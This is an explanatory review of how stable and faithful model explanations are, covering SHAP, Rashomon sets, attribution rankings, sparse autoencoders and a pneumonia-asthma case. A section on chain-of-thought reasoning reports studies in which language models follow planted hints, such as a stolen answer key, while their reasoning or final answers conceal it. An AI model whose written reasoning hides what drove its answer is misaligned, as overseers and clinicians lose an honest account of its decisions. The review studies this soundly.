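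The faithfulness scores also depend on the explanation method and its settings. Among the cases that all three models predicted correctly, feature ablation averaged between 0.81 and 0.94 across the accuracy groups, Kernel SHAP between 0.28 and 0.57, and LIME between −0.08 and 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement with the metric. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that feature ablation has an advantage, because the metric also alters inputs and records the change. LIME was the most robust method but the least faithful. Its kernel width was only 0.1 on inputs scaled to a common range, so a copy one standard deviation away gets almost no weight. A surrogate with so little effective data can return similar coefficients for similar patients even if those coefficients barely reflect the model's behaviour.

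Kernel SHAP's average faithfulness was 0.57 in the least accurate group and 0.28 in the most accurate one. This could be because more accurate models are more complex and harder to explain, or because the datasets in the most accurate group had more inputs, which 200 copies would cover less well. Separating the two explanations would require scores for each model on the same patients, with the number of copies rising with the number of inputs. Pereira and colleagues explained the same cases for all three models, so they already have the material to compare models on the same patients.

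## Why do equally accurate models give different explanations?

Retraining a model can change its explanation, even when each explanation describes its model exactly. If the new model predicts as well as the old one, accuracy gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

The models that predict about equally well on the same data form the Rashomon set. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting but plausible accounts of one event. According to Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, the statistician Leo Breiman brought the idea into modelling in 2001. The usual definition is

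R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

where F is the class of models under consideration, L is the prediction error, f* is the best model in the class, and ε is the difference in error that the developers will tolerate. Ganesh and colleagues find this too narrow, because developers also choose how to clean the data and which measures of performance matter. In their version, two models belong to the same set if they differ by no more than a chosen threshold on every measure that counts. A hospital that checks only accuracy therefore treats more models as interchangeable than one that also checks whether the predicted risks match the observed frequencies. Developers can use this freedom to pick a simple member of the set, but usually the random seed picks one for them.

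### What makes the set larger

Moving from linear models to more flexible neural networks adds candidates without removing any, because a network can reproduce any linear model. But a model counts as equally accurate only if its error is within a set tolerance of the best model in the class. If the best network is much better than the best linear model, the linear models fall outside that tolerance, and the set of equally accurate models may even shrink. More flexibility is sure to enlarge the set only when it doesn't improve the best prediction.

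Developers can't tell good models from slightly worse ones when they have few test patients. If a model is right about 85 of 100 test patients, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 76 to 91 per cent. If it is right about 8,500 of 10,000, the range is about 84.3 to 85.7 per cent. A model fitted to few training patients also depends heavily on who happened to be in the sample.

Correlated inputs, or collinearity, enlarge the set of equally accurate models. When two inputs rise and fall together, the data show how well the pair predicts the outcome but provide little evidence of how much each input contributes.

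### Two readings that always agree

Suppose a clinic takes two blood-pressure readings, x₁ and x₂, at each visit and records each as a difference from the average. The two readings are always equal in the training data. The table shows four models of a risk score and their SHAP attributions for a patient whose readings are both 1.

| Model | Attributions | Score when both readings are 1 | Score when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0 |
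|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8x₁ | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.8x₂ | (0, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂ | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2x₁ − 1.2x₂ | (2, −1.2) | 0.8 | 4.0 |

Any two weights that add up to 0.8 give the same predictions on the training data, so infinitely many models are equally accurate. Each attribution correctly describes its own model. In the last model, a high second reading appears to protect the patient.

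The last column shows the scores if the clinic starts taking the first reading while patients are still out of breath from the stairs. The readings then diverge, and the same patient scores 1.6, 0, 0.8 or 4.0 depending on which model the clinic uses. No accuracy test on the old data could have predicted this spread in scores, but the models' attributions already differed.

These are interventional SHAP values. The observational version, which takes the correlation into account, gives (0.4, 0.4) for all four models, so the explanations agree but no longer show which reading each model depends on.

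Real readings are rarely identical, and the few patients whose readings differ determine how a model divides the credit. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give a limit on how precisely a linear model can do this:

variance of (w₁ − w₂) ≥ 2σ² / ( n (1 − ρ) )

Here w₁ and w₂ are the estimated weights of two standardised inputs, σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcome, n is the number of training patients, and ρ is the correlation between the inputs. Because n is multiplied by 1 − ρ, a higher correlation requires more patients for the same precision. At a correlation of 0.98, a developer needs 50 times as many patients to estimate the difference between the weights as with uncorrelated inputs, or 25,000 instead of 500. If the correlation is exactly 1, the difference can't be estimated with any number of patients.

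### The attribution impossibility

Caraker and colleagues also prove a theorem about rankings of inputs by overall importance, measured, for example, by the average size of their SHAP values. They define three properties a user might want.

- A ranking is faithful if it puts input j above input k whenever the model gives j the larger attribution.
- A ranking is stable if it stays the same for every model that training might produce.
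- A ranking is complete if it puts one input above the other in every pair, with no ties. This is unrelated to SHAP's sum rule, which some researchers also call completeness.

The theorem assumes that for any two inputs j and k in a correlated group, j has the larger attribution in one possible model and k has it in another. A complete ranking has to place one above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is also stable, j stays above k for every model, including the one where k has the larger attribution, so the ranking is unfaithful to that model. No ranking can therefore be complete, stable and faithful at once.

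The proof is short because the assumption contains most of the conclusion. Caraker and colleagues defend the assumption with an argument from symmetry. If the two blood-pressure readings have exactly the same relation to the outcome and to everything else, swapping them in a model that relies more on x₁ gives an equally accurate model that relies more on x₂. If training is also random and doesn't favour either input, the model relies more on x₁ in half of the training runs and more on x₂ in the other half.

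Few real pairs are that symmetrical, and the theorem holds as long as two opposed models exist, no matter how rarely training would produce them. The team verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks every logical step, but it cannot check whether the assumption holds for a hospital's data.

They trained 50 XGBoost models on a breast-cancer dataset with 569 cases and 30 inputs. "Worst perimeter" and "worst area", two measures of cell size with a correlation of 0.98, changed order in the importance rankings in 48 per cent of comparisons between models, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. But another pair with a correlation of 0.82 changed order only 2 per cent of the time, because one input was clearly more important. In data on 32,581 loans, the applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86 and never changed order. The paper's subtitle, "No Feature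 Ranking Is Faithful, Stable, and Complete Under Collinearity", is therefore too broad, because correlated inputs must also be similarly important for their ranking to be unstable.

The breast-cancer models differed in their seeds and in their training and test patients. Of the 435 pairs of inputs, 162 changed order more than 10 per cent of the time. When Caraker and colleagues fixed the patients and varied only the seed, the number fell to 102. With every random step in XGBoost switched off, all the models gave identical rankings, which shows only that the program is reproducible. When they kept the seed fixed but trained on different samples of 80 per cent of the patients, 45 pairs were again unstable. A stability test that reruns the same code on the same patients would miss this instability.

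They also trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets and found 68 per cent of the datasets unstable. They counted a dataset as unstable if even one pair of correlated inputs changed order in more than a tenth of the models, a criterion that is easy to meet when there are hundreds of pairs. The rate was 35 per cent for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93 per cent for the rest. Six of the nine datasets grouped as "healthcare-related" were unstable, but one of the nine is about software defects.

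### Complexity does not have one effect

Boosting makes the way credit is divided between correlated inputs especially arbitrary. The first tree to split on one of two correlated inputs removes much of their shared signal from the errors that later trees fit, so those trees are less likely to split on the other input. Caraker and colleagues predict that at a correlation of 0.9, an idealised booster would use the favoured input 5.3 times as often as the other. In their simulations, the ratio was 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep, so the prediction is a poor guide to actual models.

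A random forest trains its trees independently, and each correlated input is used in some of them. Caraker and colleagues argue informally that the importance assigned to these inputs evens out as the number of trees grows. If so, adding trees would make the model larger and its ranking of inputs less dependent on the random seed.

Their other comparisons don't show a simple effect of complexity either. Of eight datasets, they found instability in four with 100 trees up to eight levels deep, and in six with 200 trees up to two levels deep and a faster learning rate. A difference of two datasets is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to think shallow trees reduce instability.

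Neural networks did look worse on the breast-cancer data, where 87 per cent of pairs changed order more than 10 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for XGBoost. Caraker and colleagues checked whether Kernel SHAP's random sampling was responsible by explaining one fixed network 20 times with different background data. Only 11 per cent of pairs were then unstable, so retraining accounted for most of the disagreement. The comparison with XGBoost is less clear, because they explained XGBoost with the tree-specific version of SHAP, and 569 cases are few for training a network.

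### What averaging over models gives up

Caraker and colleagues propose a method called DASH, which trains many models and averages each input's importance across them. In simulated data where inputs had a correlation of 0.9, two separate models gave correlated inputs a different order of importance 18.7 per cent of the time. Averaging over 25 models reduced this to 3.7 per cent. Recalculating SHAP on resampled data for a single model gave a rate of 18.8 per cent, because resampling the data used for the explanation doesn't show what another model would have learned.

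For worst perimeter and worst area, the rate fell from 45 per cent with single models to 30 per cent with averages of 25, and to zero with averages of 50. The zero is probably an artefact. Caraker and colleagues had trained only 50 models, so there was only one average of 50 to compare with itself. Their own formula for the number of models needed to keep the chance of a wrong order at 5 per cent is

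M = 2.71 σ² / Δ²

where Δ is now the average difference in importance between the two inputs and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. For this pair it gives about 120 models.

When two inputs are truly interchangeable, their average attributions approach a tie, so the ranking no longer orders them. Caraker and colleagues reply that the lost order was random. That is true of the training procedure, but a hospital runs one particular model. If that model is 0.8x₁, an average attribution of (0.4, 0.4) hides its total dependence on the first reading, and the staff may discover this only when that cuff breaks. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting its own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

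They also suggest reporting one total for each correlated group. All four blood-pressure models give the pair a total of 0.8, so this total is faithful and stable as long as the readings agree. The contributions have to keep their signs, because adding their absolute values would give 3.2 for the model with weights of 2 and −1.2.

### Is the disagreement due to the model or the explainer?

SHAP explanations can also change when the model stays the same, because the background data are usually a random sample. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from that of retraining by using one random seed to train the model and another to choose 100 background cases. They varied one seed at a time over five runs and compared the explanations. The models ranged from single decision trees to FT-Transformer, a transformer network for tables.

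| Dataset | Records | Inputs | Usual main source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | model |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | model |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | explainer |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | explainer |

The pattern had exceptions on the small datasets, depending on the type of model. It fits the idea that models trained on a larger sample differ less, so that the remaining disagreement comes mostly from sampling the background. But the datasets also differ in subject, number of inputs and how common the outcome is, so training on 400, 4,000 and 40,000 records from the same dataset would be a better test of sample size. The protocol changes only the training seed, not the training patients, so it probably understates how much explanations would vary if another hospital had collected the data.

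Explanations were less stable on a large dataset than on two small ones. Hwang and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP five times on FT-Transformer and identified the input that was most important on average for each person. On the two small datasets, that input came first in about 96 to 97 per cent of runs. On the larger Give Me Some Credit dataset, it came first in only 70 per cent, and two runs disagreed about the top input 43 per cent of the time, possibly because several inputs have nearly equal attributions there and small changes can reorder them.

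The choice of measure can hide disagreement between explanations. Hwang and colleagues compared the disagreement with how much randomly perturbed explanations would differ. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, when they measured the distance between attributions, the share of comparisons above this reference level rounded to zero for every model. When they compared which inputs ranked in the top three, between 10 and 65 per cent of comparisons exceeded the reference level, depending on the model and on how they sampled the background data. A doctor who sees only the top three inputs would notice a change that barely affects the distance.

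Disagreement due to the explainer is easier to fix, since analysts can use more background cases without retraining any models. Summarising the background by cluster centres is less reliable. It made repeated runs agree much better, but on Give Me Some Credit 78 to 90 per cent of the resulting top-three lists differed from those based on the full training set by more than the reference level, because the cluster centres had changed the background against which predictions were explained.

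Neural networks often varied more than the other models, though this depended on the dataset and which seed changed. Hwang and colleagues say their results do not show that the number of parameters had an effect.

### Blood pressure at the top and at the bottom

*Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Matijevic and Yau, 2026) gives a clinical example with a flexible model, a modest sample and correlated inputs. It uses data on 4,434 participants in the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a US town for decades, to predict coronary heart disease from sex, age, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, cholesterol and body mass index. The neural network has two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, so it has 2,561 parameters for six inputs, while logistic regression would have seven.

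Matijevic and Yau trained copies of the network on bootstrap samples. Each sample is as large as the original training set, but its participants are drawn at random with replacement, so it leaves out about 37 per cent of the original participants and includes some others more than once. They combined the networks into an ensemble by averaging their predictions, then computed SHAP values for the individual networks.

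Diastolic and systolic blood pressure were the two most important inputs in one network, less important in others, and among the least important in some. A cardiologist could therefore reach different conclusions about how much blood pressure affects the predictions, depending on the network, and each conclusion could be correct for that network.

Collinearity between systolic and diastolic pressure is an obvious possible cause, but it may not be the only one. If the networks differed only in how they divided attribution between the two pressures, one pressure would rank near the top in every network. If both fell in the same network, other inputs must have gained importance, perhaps age, which tends to rise with blood pressure. Ranks can also exaggerate the change, because six inputs with similar attributions can easily change places. Matijevic and Yau report accuracy for the ensemble, not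 for each member, so some networks may predict worse than others.

The ensemble gave stable predictions, but its members used the inputs differently. Matijevic and Yau therefore propose training a single network with an added penalty:

loss = ordinary prediction loss + λ × average of | log f_b(x) − log f(x) |

Here f is the network being trained, f_b is a network trained on a bootstrap sample, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On the Framingham data, the average distance between the network's predicted risk and the median prediction of the bootstrap networks fell from 0.088 to 0.057. The network remained about as good at separating people who developed heart disease from those who did not.

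They present this as a way to get stable predictions without losing interpretability, but the penalty compares only predictions. The models 0.8x₁ and 0.8x₂ make identical predictions when the readings agree, so the penalty between them is zero and cannot favour either explanation. A single network has one explanation, but another training run might produce a network with a different one. In SUPPORT, a dataset of 9,103 seriously ill hospital patients, the SHAP values of the penalised and ordinary networks had a correlation of only 0.53, compared with 0.92 on the Framingham data.

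### Larger networks can agree more

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) reports that in some cases larger networks disagree less than smaller ones. If flexibility were the main cause of disagreement, they should disagree more. The paper also discusses a theoretical argument by Emily Black and co-workers that more complex models have higher variance and therefore more room for conflicting predictions.

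Researchers trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image. Each group of 50 networks shared the same architecture, training images and pretrained weights, except for a final layer that started from random values. Accuracy varied within groups, by as much as 16 percentage points for breast ultrasound. Yet in the main experiments, with 1,000 networks, a statistical test could distinguish only two from the best in their group. The samples were too small to show that the others were truly worse. With one architecture, the diagnosis for half of the ultrasound images depended on which of the 50 networks made it.

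Lockfisch and colleagues used the other 500 networks to test the effect of size, comparing EfficientNet B0 (5.3 million parameters) with EfficientNet B4 (19.5 million). They measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen networks give the same diagnosis, rescaled so that 0 is the greatest possible disagreement and 100 is complete agreement. The last two columns show the change from B0 to B4 in percentage points.

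| Images | B0 accuracy | B4 accuracy | Change in agreement | Change in share of images with unanimous diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.0% | 99.1% | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Abdominal CT | 95.2% | 95.9% | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Retinal scans (OCT) | 86.7% | 91.1% | +2.7 | +9.9 |
| X-ray | 83.0% | 82.8% | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Breast ultrasound | 84.7% | 89.1% | +12.8 | +12.8 |

On retinal scans and breast ultrasound, the larger network was 4.4 points more accurate, and its copies agreed more with each other. On the other three datasets, accuracy and average agreement barely changed. Lockfisch and colleagues conclude that extra capacity reduces disagreement when it improves accuracy. This is partly because two networks that both give the correct diagnosis must agree. Small gains in accuracy may not be enough, since accuracy on abdominal CT rose by 0.7 points without any increase in agreement.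 Agreement can also change for individual patients when the average barely moves, as it did for 13.4 per cent of the X-ray images.

These results count against the claim that more parameters mean more arbitrary models. They don't show the effect of moving from a readable model to a neural network, because both EfficientNets already have more parameters than there were training images. They also don't show what would happen with a different sample of patients.

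Lockfisch and colleagues measured only predictions, not explanations. If two networks have the same SHAP baseline but predict different risks for a patient, the sum rule makes their attributions differ too. Better agreement on predictions therefore removes one cause of conflicting explanations, but others remain. The four blood-pressure models make the same prediction for every training patient, yet all four give different attributions.

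## Do larger neural networks and language models become harder to explain?

The evidence doesn't fit a simple rule about scale. Extra capacity made some medical-imaging networks agree more with their own copies. However, the largest of those networks had under 20 million parameters, while many language models have billions. Small language models usually explain themselves worse than larger ones from the same family. Among large models, the training method and the design of the test seem to matter more than size.

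### Guessing what a unit responds to

Researchers can try to explain a network's parts instead of its predictions. In a vision network, a unit is a channel whose output rises when an image contains some pattern, such as fur or a curved edge. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured how well people can learn that pattern from examples. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then picked which of two new images activated it more, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

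The nine networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. When shown real photographs as examples, people scored about 80 per cent on every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Training on 400 million images instead of one million did not raise scores either.

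The score of 80 per cent overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images were the most extreme in the collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images for two of the networks, scores fell sharply. With computer-generated examples, they fell almost to the level of guessing. The experiment also tests each unit as if it carried one pattern, so a network that spreads a pattern across many units would score badly even if someone could easily interpret those units together.

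### When a model writes out its reasoning

A language model can write an explanation of its own answer. Many models write out steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can form a sensible argument for an answer that something else determined, though readers tend to treat them as the reason for it.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's written reasoning short, inserted a mistake into it or replaced it with dots, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same whatever happens to the reasoning, the model probably did not need it. Cutting the reasoning short changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions.

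"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" compared models of different sizes by how often their answers changed when they wrote no reasoning. On seven of eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. Many people took this to mean that larger models reason less faithfully.

A simpler explanation is that a model may not need written steps to reach its answer. A model that recognises a textbook heart attack gives the same diagnosis with or without them, so it counts as unfaithful even if the steps name the ECG finding that determined the diagnosis. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) repeated the measurement on two other model families, Llama 2 and Pythia, and found that a normalised version of the score closely tracked accuracy. Lanham and colleagues themselves point out that reasoning written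 after the answer is settled can still be faithful.

### Does the explanation name what mattered?

Larger models do better when researchers check whether their explanations mention the real causes of their answers. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness*, inserted a word into a question and recorded whether the answer changed and whether the new explanation mentioned the word. One question asked whether a text implied that an older man was outdoors. Describing a building as "greyish" changed the model's answer from "neutral" (99.8 per cent) to "yes" (93.8 per cent), but the explanation never mentioned the colour.

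Counting only the mentions of words that mattered would be a poor measure, because a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question. Siegel and colleagues therefore use

score = correlation between "the word changed the answer" and "the explanation mentions the word"

Repeating everything gets no credit on this scale. Across 75 models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters, larger and more capable models were more faithful on every measure considered, and the trend with size held within each model family.

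Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used cases closer to clinical prediction. A model was given a short description of a patient, and it predicted an outcome such as heart disease, diabetes or the return of breast cancer and generated an explanation. A second model then predicted the first model's answer for a similar real patient who differed in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it.

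gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the second model's accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, the gain is one third of the possible improvement. The gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. It rose with each increase in model size in the Qwen 3 family and tended to rise in Gemma 3, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size stops affecting the gain once a model passes a modest level of ability.

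They also counted explanations that led all five of their guessing models to the wrong answer. These made up 15 per cent of explanations from the smallest Qwen model and 7 per cent from the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The rate for the commercial models was between 6 and 9 per cent, and the bigger model in a family did not always have the lower rate.

Part of the gain may have little to do with the model's own reasoning. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, about nine tenths of the gain remained. The model's own explanation added a further 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a sensible account of why anyone might give that answer.

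### Planted hints, and the part played by training

Another way to check written reasoning is to plant a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Young asked each question with and without a hint pointing to a wrong answer. One hint presented that answer as a Stanford professor's choice, and another presented it as taken from a stolen answer key. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

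The share of switched answers that included an acknowledgement ranged from 40 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters active per token accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation between models. With 12 models, this result is compatible with both no relation and a fairly strong one.

Training also differs between models, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and the older DeepSeek-R1 are almost equally large, but they acknowledged hints 90 and 75 per cent of the time, respectively. QwQ and OLMo 3.1, both with 32 billion parameters, scored 56 and 81 per cent. A smaller OLMo with 7 billion parameters scored 57 per cent, which is consistent with an effect of size, but it belongs to a different release. Separating the effects of size and training would require training models of several sizes with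 the same recipe. Comparisons within a model family, like those of Siegel and colleagues, come closest to this, though developers may train the small and large models differently.

Disclosure can also change a lot without any change to the model. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports tests at different reasoning-effort settings, which control how long a model works before it answers. When GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, followed a cue, its reasoning acknowledged the cue in 15 per cent of answers at the lowest effort setting, 60 per cent at the next and 82 per cent at the highest. The model followed the cue about as often at every setting. In DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2, effort made little difference to disclosure. Some of the increase may come from the measurement, because longer reasoning gives the judge more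 text in which to find an acknowledgement.

Scores also depend on the judging method. Young scored the same answers in two ways. One started with a keyword search that counted any mention of the hint, and the other used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning relied on it. For the professor hint, the first method gave a score of 97 per cent and the second 54 per cent. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under one method and seventh under the other.

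Developers have published less reassuring figures. In 2025 Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and co-workers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young attributes his higher figure for DeepSeek-R1 partly to blunter hints. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published later that year, Anthropic wrote that it did "not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Mayne and colleagues, who quote this, argue that hint tests lose their value because stronger models stop following the hints. The open models Young tested still switched to the hinted answer in 20 to 45 per cent of runs.

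Many products show only the final answer, so a doctor may never see the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87 per cent of reasoning traces but only 29 per cent of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found no link between this gap and the length of the reasoning.

### Explanations of medical answers

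*Walk the Talk?* (2025) measured how faithful models' explanations were on medical exam questions. It removed clinical details from the questions and compared the effect on the answers with the role the explanations gave those details. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, and the newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower. The plausible range for GPT-3.5 is 0.18 to 0.77, so this is weak evidence that newer models give less faithful explanations. Clinical test results tended to have a large effect on the answers, but the explanations did not consistently reflect this.

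Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model named the concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Only 23 per cent of the removals changed the answer. The rate did not rise or fall steadily with model size. It was 28 per cent for a model of 8 billion parameters, 23 per cent for one of 27 billion and 33 per cent for one of 32 billion.

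The other 77 per cent of the concepts may still have played a part. One question describes a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. If the facial features and the heart defect each point to the same syndrome, a model could use both and keep its answer when either one is removed. Removing them together would show this, as it did for the drug and the ulcer in the bleeding model.

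The measure can also err in the other direction, because a language model may change its answer when the same question is repeated. OpenBioLLM, the least consistent of the six, gave its usual answer in 73 per cent of repeated runs. With the same degree of randomness, repeating the question without removing anything would change its answer at least 27 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent after a concept was removed. For MedGemma, a medical model from Google, the corresponding figures are 4 and 23 per cent, so most of its changes probably come from the missing concept.

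This problem affects Bolla and colleagues' most striking finding, that removing a concept changed 40 per cent of incorrect answers but only 21 per cent of correct ones. They suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts. But models are also likely to be less certain when they are wrong, and uncertain answers change more easily for any reason. Repeating the unaltered question as a control would show how much of the difference this explains.

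### Features inside the network

A written explanation may leave out what happens inside the model, so some researchers examine its internal activity directly. At each layer this activity is a long list of numbers, and one number may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

activity ≈ constant + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

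Each d is a pattern called a feature, and each a is that feature's strength, which is zero for most features on any given text. Training adjusts the dictionary until a few active features can reproduce the original activity. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name it, for example "drug side effects". The dictionary depends on its training texts, because a concept that rarely appears in them contributes little to the error that training reduces.

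The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on its random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the seed. Of about 131,000 features, only 30 per cent appeared in both dictionaries. The language model did not change, so all of this disagreement comes from the explainer, as it does when SHAP draws a new background sample. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the model's activity but should not be treated as a complete list of what the model uses.

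The features that reappear seem to matter most. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that stable features carry most of the information needed to reproduce the activity and the model's predictions. Unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. As a group, they can still describe something real, because two dictionaries can divide the same small region of activity differently, just as two people can draw different pairs of axes on the same sheet of paper.

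A feature's name describes when it is active, but not whether it affects the output. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether SHAP can find the features that affect the output. They used GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained a classifier on these features to tell positive from negative film reviews, then computed SHAP values for the classifier. As a check, they strengthened one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how far this shifted its next-word prediction between "wonderful" and "awful".

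Across 116 features, the size of the SHAP value correlated with the size of the shift at only 0.26 to 0.28, depending on the classifier. SHAP and two gradient methods correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence that any of them is right.

The weak correlations are not due to SHAP alone, because SHAP explained the classifier while the check measured GPT-2. A classifier can rely on a feature that GPT-2 hardly uses to choose its next word, in which case SHAP would accurately explain the classifier but not GPT-2.

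SHAP also failed to predict the direction of the shift, with correlations near zero, but for the linear classifier the averaging makes this almost inevitable. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed SHAP values over 2,000 sentences from the same collection as the background. In a linear model, each SHAP value is the feature's difference from its background average multiplied by a constant, so the values nearly cancel when averaged, and the sign of the remainder is largely due to chance. The classifier's signed raw weights had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the shift.

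Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested SHAP by adding a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, or by deleting a sentence's only emotional word. SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79 per cent of the time after an addition, but only 52 per cent after a deletion, when guessing would give 50. This weakness could matter in a clinical note, where the missing word might be a symptom that would have changed the diagnosis. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible reason is that most features are inactive in most sentences, so a feature that becomes inactive ends up close to its background average and gets little credit.

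## What do errors in the training data do to an explanation?

Interactions, jagged functions and random sampling can make an explanation misrepresent the model, whereas errors in the training data usually lead the model itself to learn a misleading pattern. The explanation then describes that pattern correctly, so a fidelity test doesn't detect the problem. Measuring accuracy on held-out patients often doesn't reveal it either, because their records come from the same source and contain the same errors.

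### Treatment that hides a risk

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, given a patient who died and one who survived, a network assigned the higher risk to the patient who died 86 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression.

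A less accurate method, which produced readable rules, found that a history of asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia. According to the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers asked the project's doctors about this rule, and the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma so dangerous for someone with pneumonia that these patients usually went straight into hospital, often into intensive care. This care brought their death rate below that of other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

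The team assumed that the neural network had learned that asthma lowered risk, and decided not to use it on patients. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern, but whose asthma weight they could change by hand. They could have found a way to correct the network for asthma too, but they didn't know what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive care, the network might have recommended sending them home.

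An invented example shows why the usual checks miss this. Suppose that 15 per cent of pneumonia patients with asthma die with ordinary care and 5 per cent with intensive care, and that 10 per cent of those without asthma die. Every patient with asthma in the training data received intensive care, so an accurate model predicts a 5 per cent risk for them. If a tenth of the background patients have asthma, the SHAP baseline is 9.5 per cent and asthma contributes −4.5 percentage points to their predicted risk.

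That contribution accurately describes the model, and a retrained model would give nearly the same contribution. The prediction is also accurate for held-back patients, whose doctors treated them in the same way as the patients in the training data. But if a hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8 per cent, patients with asthma lose the care that kept their risk low, and 15 per cent of them die.

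The doctors noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew, but they might have missed a smaller distortion. In the invented example, asthma's apparent effect depends on how many of the patients with asthma received intensive care.

| Share with asthma who received intensive care | Their recorded death rate | Difference from other patients |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | −5 points |
| 70% | 8% | −2 points |
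| 50% | 10% | 0 |
| 30% | 12% | +2 points |
| None | 15% | +5 points |

If half of the patients with asthma received intensive care, the model would learn that asthma makes no difference to risk. If 30 per cent did, asthma would appear to raise the risk, as a doctor expects, but by less than half of the true amount. Checking for effects in a surprising direction would not reveal this error.

Caruana and colleagues later analysed 14,199 pneumonia patients from the project with a model that people can read as a set of graphs. It also associated asthma with lower risk. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the original project had not recognised those two associations as problems. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, but call for further investigation before anyone edits the model.

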